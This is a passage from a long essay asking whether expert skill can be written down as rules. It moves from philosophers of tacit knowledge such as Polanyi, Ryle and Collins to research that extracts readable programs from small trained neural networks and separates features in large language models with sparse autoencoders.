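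Ryle accepted that it is "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. Izaak Walton did this for fishing, Mrs Beeton for cookery and Aristotle for reasoning, each by extracting principles from people who already had the skill. A good chess player, he wrote, observes tactical principles without thinking of them and "just plays according to them". In Quine's terms, Ryle accepted that such rules fit the expert's behaviour but denied that they guide it.

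Ryle's chess example shows that a rule can depend on the skill of whoever applies it. "Attack when your opponent is weak" is useless to a player who can't recognise weakness. But not every rule is like this. Someone who patiently worked through Shapiro's nine decision trees for the pawn-and-rook endgame would classify every position correctly, however badly he played chess otherwise. Ryle could answer that this person is merely accurate, not clever, and that he still needs to know how to read a tree. Both points are fair, but they mean only that the rules have replaced a rare skill with common ones. Goldberg's clerk has to add and subtract, but he doesn't need to know anything about psychosis. A computer running the rules doesn't need even the common skills. Its circuits carry out each instruction without looking up another, so the regress stops there.

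### Polanyi's cyclist

Michael Polanyi had a theory of why skilled people can't say what they do. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) gives the example of someone learning to feel his way in the dark with a stick. At first the learner notices the stick jerking against his palm. With practice he stops attending to the jerks and feels the tip of the stick touching things. Polanyi describes this as attending from the jerks to the object, and calls awareness of the jerks subsidiary and awareness of the object focal. Focusing on the parts can destroy the whole they form. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers may paralyse himself, and a word repeated often enough becomes a meaningless noise. People also rely on some clues they can't experience at all, such as the eye-muscle contractions that help them see an object as having a constant size.

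This plausibly explains why experts leave so much out when they talk, but it concerns only the expert's own attention. Someone who films the pianist can look at the fingers as long as he likes without spoiling the music. Polanyi considers a similar case, in which a physiologist has completely mapped what happens in the eyes and brain of a man looking at something. He points out that the physiologist still wouldn't see what the man sees. That is true, but the physiologist would have the map, and nobody expects rules to supply the experience of seeing. Polanyi similarly refuses to ascribe thought or feeling to a machine "however perfectly it would reproduce the outward actions" of a mind. This objection applies even if a machine can reproduce every action.

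His most famous example is cycling. A rider who is tipping to one side has to steer towards that side, along a curve whose radius depends on his speed and on how far he is leaning. In a steady turn, the rider stays balanced when the radius $r$, the speed $v$ and the angle of lean $\alpha$ are related like this, with $g$ for the acceleration due to gravity:

$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\alpha}$$

Polanyi gives the approximate version for small angles, in which the radius $r$ is proportional to $v^2/\alpha$. At a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres at 5 metres per second and about 117 metres at twice that speed. Nobody learns to ride by memorising the formula, and Polanyi concludes that such knowledge is "ineffectual, unless known tacitly".

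Polanyi is right that riders can't use the rule, because they have no time to measure an angle and calculate a radius before they fall. But the rule can still be stated, and he states it himself in a single line. A motor on the handlebars could use a rule of this kind if it had sensors for speed and lean. Its designer would need to add quite a lot, including how quickly to turn the handlebars, but all of that would be ordinary engineering.

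Elsewhere in the essay, Polanyi claims that students who learn to identify diseases, rocks and plants acquire knowledge that "cannot be put into words, nor even conveyed by pictures". The chick-sexing experiment counts against this as a general claim, because novices improved a lot after reading one sheet of instructions. However, nobody has shown that a longer text would cover the rare types that the sheet left out.

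Polanyi also argues that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", because people have to understand and apply any explicit statement tacitly. This argument is close to Ryle's regress and applies to filling in tax forms as much as to cycling, so it doesn't show which skills, if any, nobody could write down.

In a less familiar part of the essay, Polanyi argues that no account of the parts alone can explain the whole. The laws of physics govern every part of a watch, but someone who knew only those laws would not know that the watch tells the time or how its spring and wheels work together to do so. Likewise, nobody can derive the grammar of a language from its vocabulary. These examples give good reason to expect that a complete description at too low a level will baffle its readers. But a watchmaker can explicitly describe how the spring and wheels work together.

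Some readers take Polanyi to mean that tacit knowledge can never become explicit. The organisation theorist Haridimos Tsoukas, for example, criticises management writers who treat it as knowledge awaiting "translation", arguing that Polanyi considered it essentially ineffable. Tsoukas is probably right about Polanyi's view. But even when a person's act of combining clues cannot be put into words, anyone who studies the clues can find out what they are and how they affect the person's behaviour.

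The economist David Autor used the name "Polanyi's paradox" for a more practical problem, the difficulty of programming computers to do tasks that people do easily but can't explain. The problem arises when programmers start from what people tell them. Autor saw machine learning as one way around it, because a program that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state the procedure. If the program succeeds, the task is automated even though nobody has written down how to do it.

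### Rules that do not apply themselves

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a problem that applies even to rules as clear as those of arithmetic. Saul Kripke's 1982 book is the most widely discussed commentary on the passages where he raises it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) centres on that book. PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on Meaning* summarises Kripke's example. Someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All his past answers fit both rules, but if he meant "quus", he should have answered 5 this time.

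He might reply that he was following a more basic rule, such as counting two heaps of marbles together. But the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. A rule for interpreting the first rule would need its own rule of interpretation, and the encyclopedia article *Wittgenstein* points out that no highest rule ends the series. This undermines what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* describes as the common-sense picture, in which a rule people grasped in the past settles what they should say now. In Wittgenstein's words, it seems that "no course of action could be determined by a rule".

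Wittgenstein wrote that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they call obeying the rule or going against it. He did not conclude that nobody can follow rules. On one common reading, training and shared practice lead people to continue in the same way without a further rule for doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* makes clear that Kripke does not endorse the sceptic's argument either.

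Whatever its solution, the puzzle can't show that skills such as cycling are beyond explicit rules, because it applies equally to addition. If it proved that nobody can write down a surgeon's skill, it would also prove that nobody can write down a multiplication table. Kripke considered the reply that a machine settles the matter, since its construction fixes what answer it will give. He objected that real machines are finite and break down, so somebody has to decide which of their answers are mistakes. But that decision is about what the machine ought to do, and an engineer can describe what a faulty calculator actually does without knowing what its makers meant by "plus".

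The "quus" example is more useful as a warning to anyone who tries to recover a rule from behaviour. Any finite record fits many rules, and those rules may give different answers for the next case. Shapiro didn't have this problem with his endgame because he could check every position. Researchers who study patients or ball games can't check every case, so they have to prefer simpler rules, test them on unusual cases, or find out how the behaviour comes about.

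### Experts who have left rules behind

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, offered a theory of how people become experts. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), a report for the US Air Force, argues that learners depend on rules at first and rely more and more on experience of particular cases.

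| Stage | What the learner does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies fixed rules to features that anyone can recognise | A chess player adds up the values of the pieces |
| Competence | Recognises patterns learned from examples and applies guidelines to them | He notices "weakness on the king's side" |
| Proficiency | Sees a whole situation in the light of a goal and applies a maxim | He ignores an unbalanced pawn structure that doesn't affect his plan |
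| Expertise | Responds to the situation without any rule | A good move comes to mind at once |
| Mastery | Becomes absorbed and stops monitoring himself | Performance rises above even the expert's usual level |

Much of the evidence comes from what performers say about learning a skill, including interviews with pilots. Expert pilots report that they no longer feel they are controlling an aeroplane, only that they are flying. The stages may well accurately describe what becoming an expert is like. But Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers and Horsey's work on chick sexers give reason to doubt that such reports reveal how experts decide.

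The Dreyfuses also cite experiments on reasoning. In one, people saw four cards marked A, D, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They had to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but few people get this right. In a later experiment, 24 people imagined sorting post and looked for sealed envelopes without a fivepenny stamp. This task has the same logical form, and 22 of them got it right, while 7 got an abstract version right. This is good evidence that people do not simply apply a general rule of logic to every problem. They may still be using narrower rules about familiar situations such as checking stamps.

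Another of the Dreyfuses' examples may even count against them. In a laboratory study, judges set bail according to published guidelines, but in real courtrooms they relied heavily on what attorneys and probation officers recommended. The Dreyfuses conclude that experience had taught the judges to trust experts instead of applying rules. But "do what the probation officer recommends" is a rule, and a much simpler one than most sentencing guidelines. It might fit the judges' behaviour quite well, even if no judge would describe his work that way.

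The Dreyfuses' case against rules is empirical, even in their own view. They admit that there is "no in-principle argument" to show that the brain doesn't store patterns as abstract rules about simple features. They say only that there was no experimental evidence that it did, and that it seemed more plausible that the brain stores whole experiences without breaking them into pieces. Their case has since become weaker for the kinds of chess pattern they mention. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation scored such patterns from the positions of the pieces alone. Combined with a fast search, its rules were enough to beat a grandmaster, though they may be quite unlike what goes on in a grandmaster's head.

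The later success of neural networks supports the Dreyfuses' doubt that skill consists of rules that a teacher or programmer could formulate in advance. The neural network that replaced Stockfish's hand-written evaluation learned from examples and was better. But the success of neural networks undermines Hubert Dreyfus's doubt that digital computers could match human experts, which he held largely because he thought computers had to work by rules. A neural network runs on a digital computer, which applies fixed arithmetic to simple inputs such as the brightness of a pixel. Whether this arithmetic counts as "abstract rules" depends on how one uses the phrase, but a machine that does nothing else can evidently recognise whole situations. In 1988 the brothers wrote more favourably about neural networks than about hand-written programs, though they suspected that a network would need something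 like a human body and human needs to generalise as people do.

### Knowledge that belongs to a group

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, thinks arguments like these go wrong by treating tacit knowledge as one thing. He began in the early 1970s by studying how scientists learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. Laboratories that relied on published papers alone could not get one to work. Every successful builder had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins recalls describing the process as more like learning a language than gathering separate pieces of information.

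He now thinks that much of what the laser builders passed on in person was what he calls relational tacit knowledge, which stays unspoken for no deep reason. People may be keeping secrets, for instance, or may not realise what someone else needs to know. The length of one electrical lead in the laser turned out to matter, but a scientist who had happened to use a short one might never think to mention it. Anyone can put such knowledge into words once they notice that it is missing. Many of the steps that surgeons left out when teaching seem to be of this kind.

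Somatic tacit knowledge depends on what human bodies and brains can do, and balancing on a bicycle is the standard example. Collins thinks people can explain this kind too, at least in principle, even though riders can't use the explanation. He mentions cycling on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong and a bicycle would take roughly two and a half times as long to tip over. If gravity were weak enough, a rider might have time to apply Polanyi's formula deliberately. Whether a rider can use the formula therefore depends on whether he can think fast enough to apply it before he falls.

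*Tacit knowledge and its antonyms (2012)*, a philosophical critique, objects that Collins confuses a process with someone's knowledge of it. A scientist who explains how a body balances on a bicycle has made the process explicit, but not the rider's knowledge of it. The objection seems fair if the aim is to understand what riders know. It matters less to someone who wants rules that would keep a bicycle upright, because they need only correct rules for the process.

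Collins makes his strongest claim about collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a society and which people acquire by living in it. The rules of language are an example, and Monoskop's *Harry Collins* notes that cycling also involves some of this knowledge. A rider in traffic has to know what drivers in that country expect of him. In two of Collins's own examples, what counts as good depends on what other people in the group accept. A machine could do much of a master baker's work, but the baker also has to judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal before customers would find it unacceptable. A martial artist could defeat his opponent by hitting him with a baseball bat, but that would not be a good move.

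Collins says that people can't make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that small improvements on present knowledge won't be enough. He adds that some genius might explain the social world tomorrow. He is often read as saying that nobody could ever make this knowledge explicit, but his claim is a forecast about research and doesn't establish a limit in principle.

The forecast has some basis. A baker's standards can change without anyone announcing it, and a written rule would still reflect the old ones. Digital had a similar problem with XCON, but it could tell its programmers about each new part. No one can tell the baker's programmer that customers have started to like a darker crust, so he would have to keep watching what they buy and what they send back.

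## Which trained neural networks have been turned into readable programs?

The philosophical arguments do not settle whether an outside observer could write down a given skill. Observers of a neural network have the advantage of being able to read every weight and rerun the network with any part switched off. Researchers have used this access to turn some small trained networks into readable programs. Each network does one narrow task, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list.

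Most of the trained networks that have been turned into readable programs are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which can be words, numbers or other symbols, and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the sequence. Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) update these lists. An attention head gives each position a weighted average of information from earlier positions, while an MLP transforms each position's list separately. After the last layer, the network converts a position's list into a score for every possible next token, and the highest-scoring token is its answer.

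### Adding numbers on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do it on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

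At first the network only memorised the training sums. It soon got those right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and Nanda and colleagues examined the weights to find out what caused it.

They concluded that the network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and stores the point as a cosine and a sine. It then adds the two angles with identities from school trigonometry:

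$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Here is 10 + 3 on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. Ten is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. Three is at 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The cosine of the sum is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and its sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the sum is at 30 degrees, or one o'clock.

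To turn this point into an answer, the network scores every candidate. For a candidate at angle $\gamma$ the score is

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

If the right answer is one o'clock, it scores 1, two o'clock scores 0.87 and seven o'clock scores −1. On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are only about 3 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998. A tiny error could make the next number score higher. The network therefore uses five clocks at once. Adding one moves the hand by 14 places on one clock, and by 35, 41, 42 and 52 places on the others. If all five clocks count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the next number about −2.

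Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Of the 512 units in the MLP, 433 closely followed a formula based on one of the five clocks. When they replaced those units with their formulas, accuracy did not change and the loss rose by only 3 per cent. Removing any one of the clocks from the output seriously harmed performance. Removing everything except the clocks cut the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the network's output had been making its predictions worse.

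The same analysis explained the sudden jump in test accuracy. The clock mechanism had been growing gradually since about the 1,400th pass, long before the jump, which came when training removed the memorised answers. Training included weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, and the general method needs smaller weights than memorised sums do. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never made the jump. Barez and colleagues describe later work that treats grokking as a competition between the general and memorised solutions. This theory correctly predicted that a network can also lose the general solution, which researchers call ungrokking.

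### A dispute about how the addition works

Other networks seemed to do the same sums differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention so that the network could not use it to multiply, which the clock method requires. They found a method that averages the two points instead of adding the angles, which gives a point inside the circle. On an ordinary clock, 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 8 and 5 all add up to 1, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on one straight line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so finding the line gives the answer. They called this the pizza algorithm because the lines divide the circle into slices.

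The pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, but their sums differ. The network compensates for this by using several circles on which different pairs are opposite. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only one circle left, and 91.4 per cent with three.

Researchers may have to start again with every new network if networks trained on the same sums can learn unrelated methods. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the methods are versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided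 by 13. Each group of units in the network similarly narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the right answer fits all the sets well. The network needs few groups, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, the number at which the sums wrap around to zero.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that networks learn the clock method at all. They compared hundreds of trained networks and also examined a "clock" network published by Zhong's group, whose first layer had the disc-shaped pattern of the pizza method. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) adds that the random starting weights determine which clock speeds a network ends up with.

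Everyone in this dispute accepts the circles and the waves, but they disagree about the middle step, where the network combines the two numbers. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, Nanda's description passed demanding tests despite being wrong about that step. The dispute doesn't matter to anyone who only wants correct sums, because they could always use the rule "add, then subtract 113 if necessary". But it shows how hard it is to establish that a description matches what a network actually does, even when the network is tiny and many groups have studied it.

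### Python code from recurrent networks

Nanda and colleagues' analysis took a lot of manual work. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to automate the whole process for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a short list of numbers as memory.

For each task, their software first searched for the smallest network that got every test answer right. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so the software then simplified the weights. Next, it recorded the network's memory over many inputs. For a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states formed four tight clusters, enough to represent two yes/no values. The software labelled each cluster with a pair of these values, made a table of how each input moves the memory from one cluster to another, and looked for the shortest formulas that reproduce the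 table.

The result was a short Python program that adds column by column and carries, as children learn to do at school. The output digit is 1 if an odd number of the three inputs (two digits and the carry) are 1. The new carry is 1 if at least two of the three are, which is the same rule as the committee's majority vote. Here the program adds 3 (011 in binary) and 1 (001), starting from the right:

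| Column | Digits | Carry in | Output digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 100, which is binary for 4. Michaud and colleagues also used proof-checking software to confirm that the program adds any two binary numbers, including ones longer than those they had tested. So for this small skill, the rules extracted from the network's memory states are complete, readable and checkable.

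The method worked on 32 of 62 tasks. In a comparison that is now out of date, GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, wrote correct programs from examples for 30 of the 62, but it failed on 13 of the 32 that the method solved. Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the method's 30 failures all involved networks that had the skill. In some of these failures, the clusters were blurred, so the table contained a few wrong entries and no formula fitted it. Other networks, such as one that reports which digit has appeared most often, kept a continuously varying quantity in memory, which the software could not handle.

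The software succeeded with addition in base 2 but failed in bases 3 to 7. Carrying works the same way in every base, and each of these networks added perfectly, so a short program with the same behaviour exists. The limit here seems to be practical, and Michaud and colleagues say many of their failures were near misses.

Simplifying the weights made the extracted programs much easier to read. For example, one network added up the last five numbers it received. Without simplification, the program extracted from it was full of lines such as "next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480". After simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them. Both programs are explicit rules, but hardly anyone could tell what the longer, unsimplified one was for.

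### Decompiling transformers into RASP

The most thorough work of this kind on ordinary transformers is by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a programming language from 2021 whose basic operations correspond to things a transformer can do. Other researchers had already written software that turns RASP programs into transformers. Huang and colleagues went in the opposite direction, starting from small transformers that they had trained in the usual way. Their version of the language has four main operations:

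| Operation | What it does | Matching part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one | Attention head |
| Aggregate | Averages information from those positions, weighted by the scores | Attention head |
| Element-wise operation | Transforms the information at a single position | MLP |
| Project | Turns information into scores for the next token | Output layer |

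The first step is an exact translation. In a transformer, every component adds its output to the same list of numbers, so a single number can mix contributions from many sources. The translation gives each contribution its own variable. For instance, information about a token can reach the output directly, through an attention head, or through one head and then another, and each route becomes a separate variable. Because the transformer adds the contributions together, keeping them apart and adding them later gives the same result.

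The translation also makes the variables easier to read. A number in the original list usually can't be interpreted by itself, but most variables in the program have one entry for each possible token or position, so a reader can look up, for example, how strongly the token "23" attends to the token "14".

Huang and colleagues prove that the program behaves identically to the transformer if a fixed calculation can replace layer normalisation without changing the results. Layer normalisation is a step, repeated at several points in a transformer, that rescales lists of numbers by an amount that depends on the input. When the replacement changes the results slightly, the program only approximates the transformer.

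An exact translation can still be too long for a reader to use, because the number of routes through the network grows rapidly as layers are added. Huang and colleagues trained two networks to find the most frequent symbol in a string. The program for the one-layer network had 56 lines, while the program for the four-layer network had 16,201,616.

They then prune the program. The software attaches an adjustable gate to each piece and trains the gates to shut off as many pieces as possible while keeping the predictions close to the original ones. It works in stages and discards whole groups of lines early on, so it never has to write out all 16 million. Both programs for the most frequent symbol shrank to three lines:

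1. Average all the tokens so far, which gives each symbol's share of the string.
2. Use these shares as the scores.
3. Turn the scores into a prediction.

For the string "b a b c b", the shares are 0.2 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.2 for c, so the answer is b. A reader can see that this works for a string of any length.

Finally, the software tries to replace the remaining tables of learned numbers with simple ready-made operations, such as "select the same token" or "select the position just before this one". It keeps a replacement if the program still matches the model. If no operation fits, the software tries to reduce the table's values to a few whole numbers, or a person studies the table directly.

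A program for copying a list shows how the operations work together. The transformer receives a list of numbers with no repeats, such as 14, 23, 6, 9, followed by a separator, and has to write the list out again. The program first makes every position select the one just before it and store that token:

| Token at this position | Stored token |
|---|---|
| 14 | start marker |
| 23 | 14 |
| 6 | 23 |
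| 9 | 6 |

Suppose the program has already written 14 and 23. The current token is 23, so the program selects the position whose stored token is 23. That position holds a 6, so the program writes 6. The current token is now 6, and the same step produces 9. Special handling of the markers starts the copy at 14 and stops it after 9. The method relies on the list having no repeats, because a second 23 could be followed by a different number. Researchers had previously found this mechanism by hand in language models and named it an induction head, but here the software recovered it automatically.

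The other programs are similar. The sorting program repeatedly fetches the smallest number larger than the current one. The program that checks brackets nested up to four deep allows another opening bracket only while fewer than four are unclosed. The programs for two and twelve levels are more complicated because they give opening and closing brackets different weights, for no obvious reason.

### When decompilation works

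Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task they took the model that did best on long inputs. The tasks included algorithms and formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey a rule, such as all strings with an even number of a's.

| Type of task | Models that generalised to longer inputs | Decompiled | Models that did not generalise | Decompiled |
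|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Earlier theorists had predicted such a link. A three-line program that doesn't depend on length works on long strings as well as short ones, so a network that carries out such a program should generalise. A network that relies on a mix of tricks specific to the lengths it was trained on will probably fail on new ones, and it may have no short program to find. Huang and colleagues therefore see their failures on these models as a finding about the models rather than a fault in the method.

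Another possible explanation is that the program must also match the model on long inputs, and a model that fails on those may behave too erratically for any simple program to match. Huang and colleagues tested this with six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs but mostly very inaccurate on the longest. When they required a match only on short inputs, they could decompile three of the six. They still could not decompile the other three, even though those models were almost perfect on the short inputs.

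The link between whether a model generalises and whether it can be decompiled is strong but not perfect. The researchers also trained ten copies of the model for each of the eight algorithms, starting from different random weights. For a task that interleaves three majority votes, they decompiled two of the ten copies, although none had generalised. For copying lists in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, all ten copies generalised, but the researchers could decompile only seven.

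In the five formal languages where a model generalised but decompilation failed, no fixed calculation could replace layer normalisation. One of these languages was brackets nested up to three deep. The method worked for depths of two, four and twelve, so the difficulty of the rule was hardly the obstacle. The network may have learned an awkward way of applying the rule, or the decompilation software may have missed a simple one.

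"Decompiled" is also defined fairly loosely here. The program has to give the same answer as the model on at least 90 per cent of a random sample of inputs, a threshold that Huang and colleagues say they chose by common sense. An answer counts only if it agrees at every scored position, but a successful program can still differ from the model on one input in ten. The full translation may be exact, but it can run to 16 million lines, and the short program trades exactness for readability. That trade is reasonable for someone who wants to know how a network sorts a list, but it would be a poor one for someone worried about what a model does in rare cases.

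Programs were also useful for comparing networks. The ten copies trained to find the most frequent symbol had seven different circuits among them after pruning, but all ten gave the same program. The circuits differed in details that the program omits, such as which head did the averaging. But for copying a list backwards, nine decompiled copies gave four different programs.

### Networks built to be readable

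Researchers can train a network whose parts are simple from the start, instead of decompiling an ordinary one. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, the Discrete Transformer. It always stores each quantity as a separate number. Each attention head can fetch only one earlier value, and each small arithmetic unit normally takes only two inputs. Early in training, the network can blend several options at each of these points, but training gradually forces it to use just one.

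After training, software checks whether each head looks back a fixed number of steps or fetches the largest or smallest recent value. It also searches for a formula that fits each arithmetic unit. One network had to report whether exactly one of the last two bits was a 1. The extracted code contained numbers such as −0.41 and 3.57, but with its coefficients tidied up it simplified to

$$y = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

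This gives 0 for two zeros, 1 for a zero and a one, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for two ones.

Programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, and Michaud's method was perfect on 21. Unlike Michaud's method, the Discrete Transformer can also handle continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. Its worst result was 2 per cent accuracy, on the motion of a particle in a magnetic field. The comparison favours readable programs somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula-finding software could not express.

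The network's design also influences which program it learns. The network normally used arithmetic to find the larger of two numbers. When Zhang and colleagues removed its arithmetic units, it learned to fetch the larger number with an attention head instead.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes a transformer readable by giving up some of its power. Some tasks may need more layers as the input gets longer, whereas a recurrent network can keep updating its memory. Extracting a program from a Discrete Transformer also doesn't explain how an ordinary transformer does the same task. In that respect, the approach is like Rudin's simple models for predicting crime. It could still be very useful if the readable network performed well enough to use. Weight-sparse language models, in which training forces most weights to zero, apply a related idea to text.

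### What the successful cases have in common

In nearly all these cases, a person could have written the program before anyone trained the network. The researchers chose tasks such as addition, sorting and bracket matching partly because they have short, exact rules, which made success easier to recognise and the ready-made operations in Huang's library more likely to fit. The results show that training can produce a network that follows a short rule and that researchers can sometimes recover it, but they can't show that such a rule exists for skills where nobody knows one, such as recognising a face or judging how hard to push an instrument.

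The networks also worked with clean inputs, usually a small set of symbols, and each learned only one task. Most did it almost perfectly, even on examples unlike those in training. This makes a network easier to explain, perhaps partly because there are few exceptions to account for. After grokking, Nanda's network had lost its memorised answers and contained little except the general method.

How easily a network can be turned into a readable program seems to depend more on how regular its learned method is than on how many weights it has. The addition network that Nanda and colleagues explained has over 200,000 weights, based on the dimensions they give, far more than the ARC test networks that researchers still struggle to understand.

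These cases refute step 5 of the inference from human experts if that step is about every learned model. The binary adder learned its skill from examples, and that skill is now written in a few lines of Python. Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim is about frontier models, however, and Huang and colleagues partly agree with it. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied and includes both grammar and facts about the world. But they think it may contain short programs for particular jobs, as the induction heads in real language models suggest, and they leave the search for these to future work.

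## How much of a large language model can be explained today?

If a network only sorts lists, researchers can describe it with a sorting program. A large language model uses the same weights to translate, do arithmetic, answer chemistry questions and perform many other tasks, and nobody has a full list of these tasks. So researchers first try to find out which features the model uses, and then how those features affect one another, instead of looking for a single program.

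### Why single units mislead

Single units, often called neurons, are the natural place to start, but many are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. In one small language model, Anthropic's researchers found a unit that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Attention heads are no easier to label, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

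The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. For example, a layer with two units can represent three features by giving each one a direction, like clock hands pointing to three, seven and eleven o'clock. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each unit's value by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction and adding the results.

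| Active features | First unit | Second unit | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network treats negative readings as zero, it can read any single feature perfectly. When two features are active at once, each is read at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works best when few features are active together. That is plausible for text, since most sentences have nothing to do with chess or Korean. A network with thousands of units can fit a huge number of directions that barely interfere with one another. But someone who watched only the first unit would see it respond to all three features and could not say what it stood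 for.

Barez and colleagues warn that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Units can respond to several unrelated things even in a network with enough units for each feature to have its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this mixing. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activity at one place inside it, which gives a list of numbers $h$ for each token. The first half of the autoencoder turns $h$ into a much longer list of strengths $z_1, z_2, \dots$, one for each candidate feature. The second half stores a direction $d_i$ for each candidate and tries to rebuild $h$ by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

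$$\hat{h} = z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + \dots$$

Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots)$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second penalizes the use of features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Strengths can't be negative, so the autoencoder keeps the penalty low by leaving nearly all of them at zero.

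Without the penalty, many combinations of strengths would rebuild the same activity equally well. When A and B are both active in the example above, the two units have the values 0.5 and 0.87. Strengths of 1 for A and 1 for B rebuild these values exactly, but so do strengths of 2 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The first solution has a penalty of $2\lambda$ and the second $5\lambda$, so training favours the first.

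Researchers then collect the passages on which each candidate feature is strongest, and a person or another language model describes what they have in common. Researchers can test the description by changing the feature's strength. For example, when Anthropic's researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, their model began generating claims that it was the bridge. Autoencoders have produced millions of features from large models, and many are much easier to label than single units.

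### What the features leave out

Researchers measure what an autoencoder misses by replacing the language model's real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model performs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that GPT-4, using the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features, did only as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power. In another experiment, the much smaller GPT-2 lost 10 per cent of its performance with a dictionary trained on text from one task, and 40 per cent with a dictionary trained on general text.

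The GPT-4 result can seem worse or better depending on the measure. Language models improve slowly as computing power increases, so a model trained with a tenth as much may still be quite capable. The same reconstruction could also score high on the share of the loss it recovers, because that score compares it with removing that part of the model entirely. Neither measure shows which abilities suffered. Researchers can also predict much of the error from the original activity with a simple formula, so it isn't just random noise. This suggests that autoencoders systematically miss something structured.

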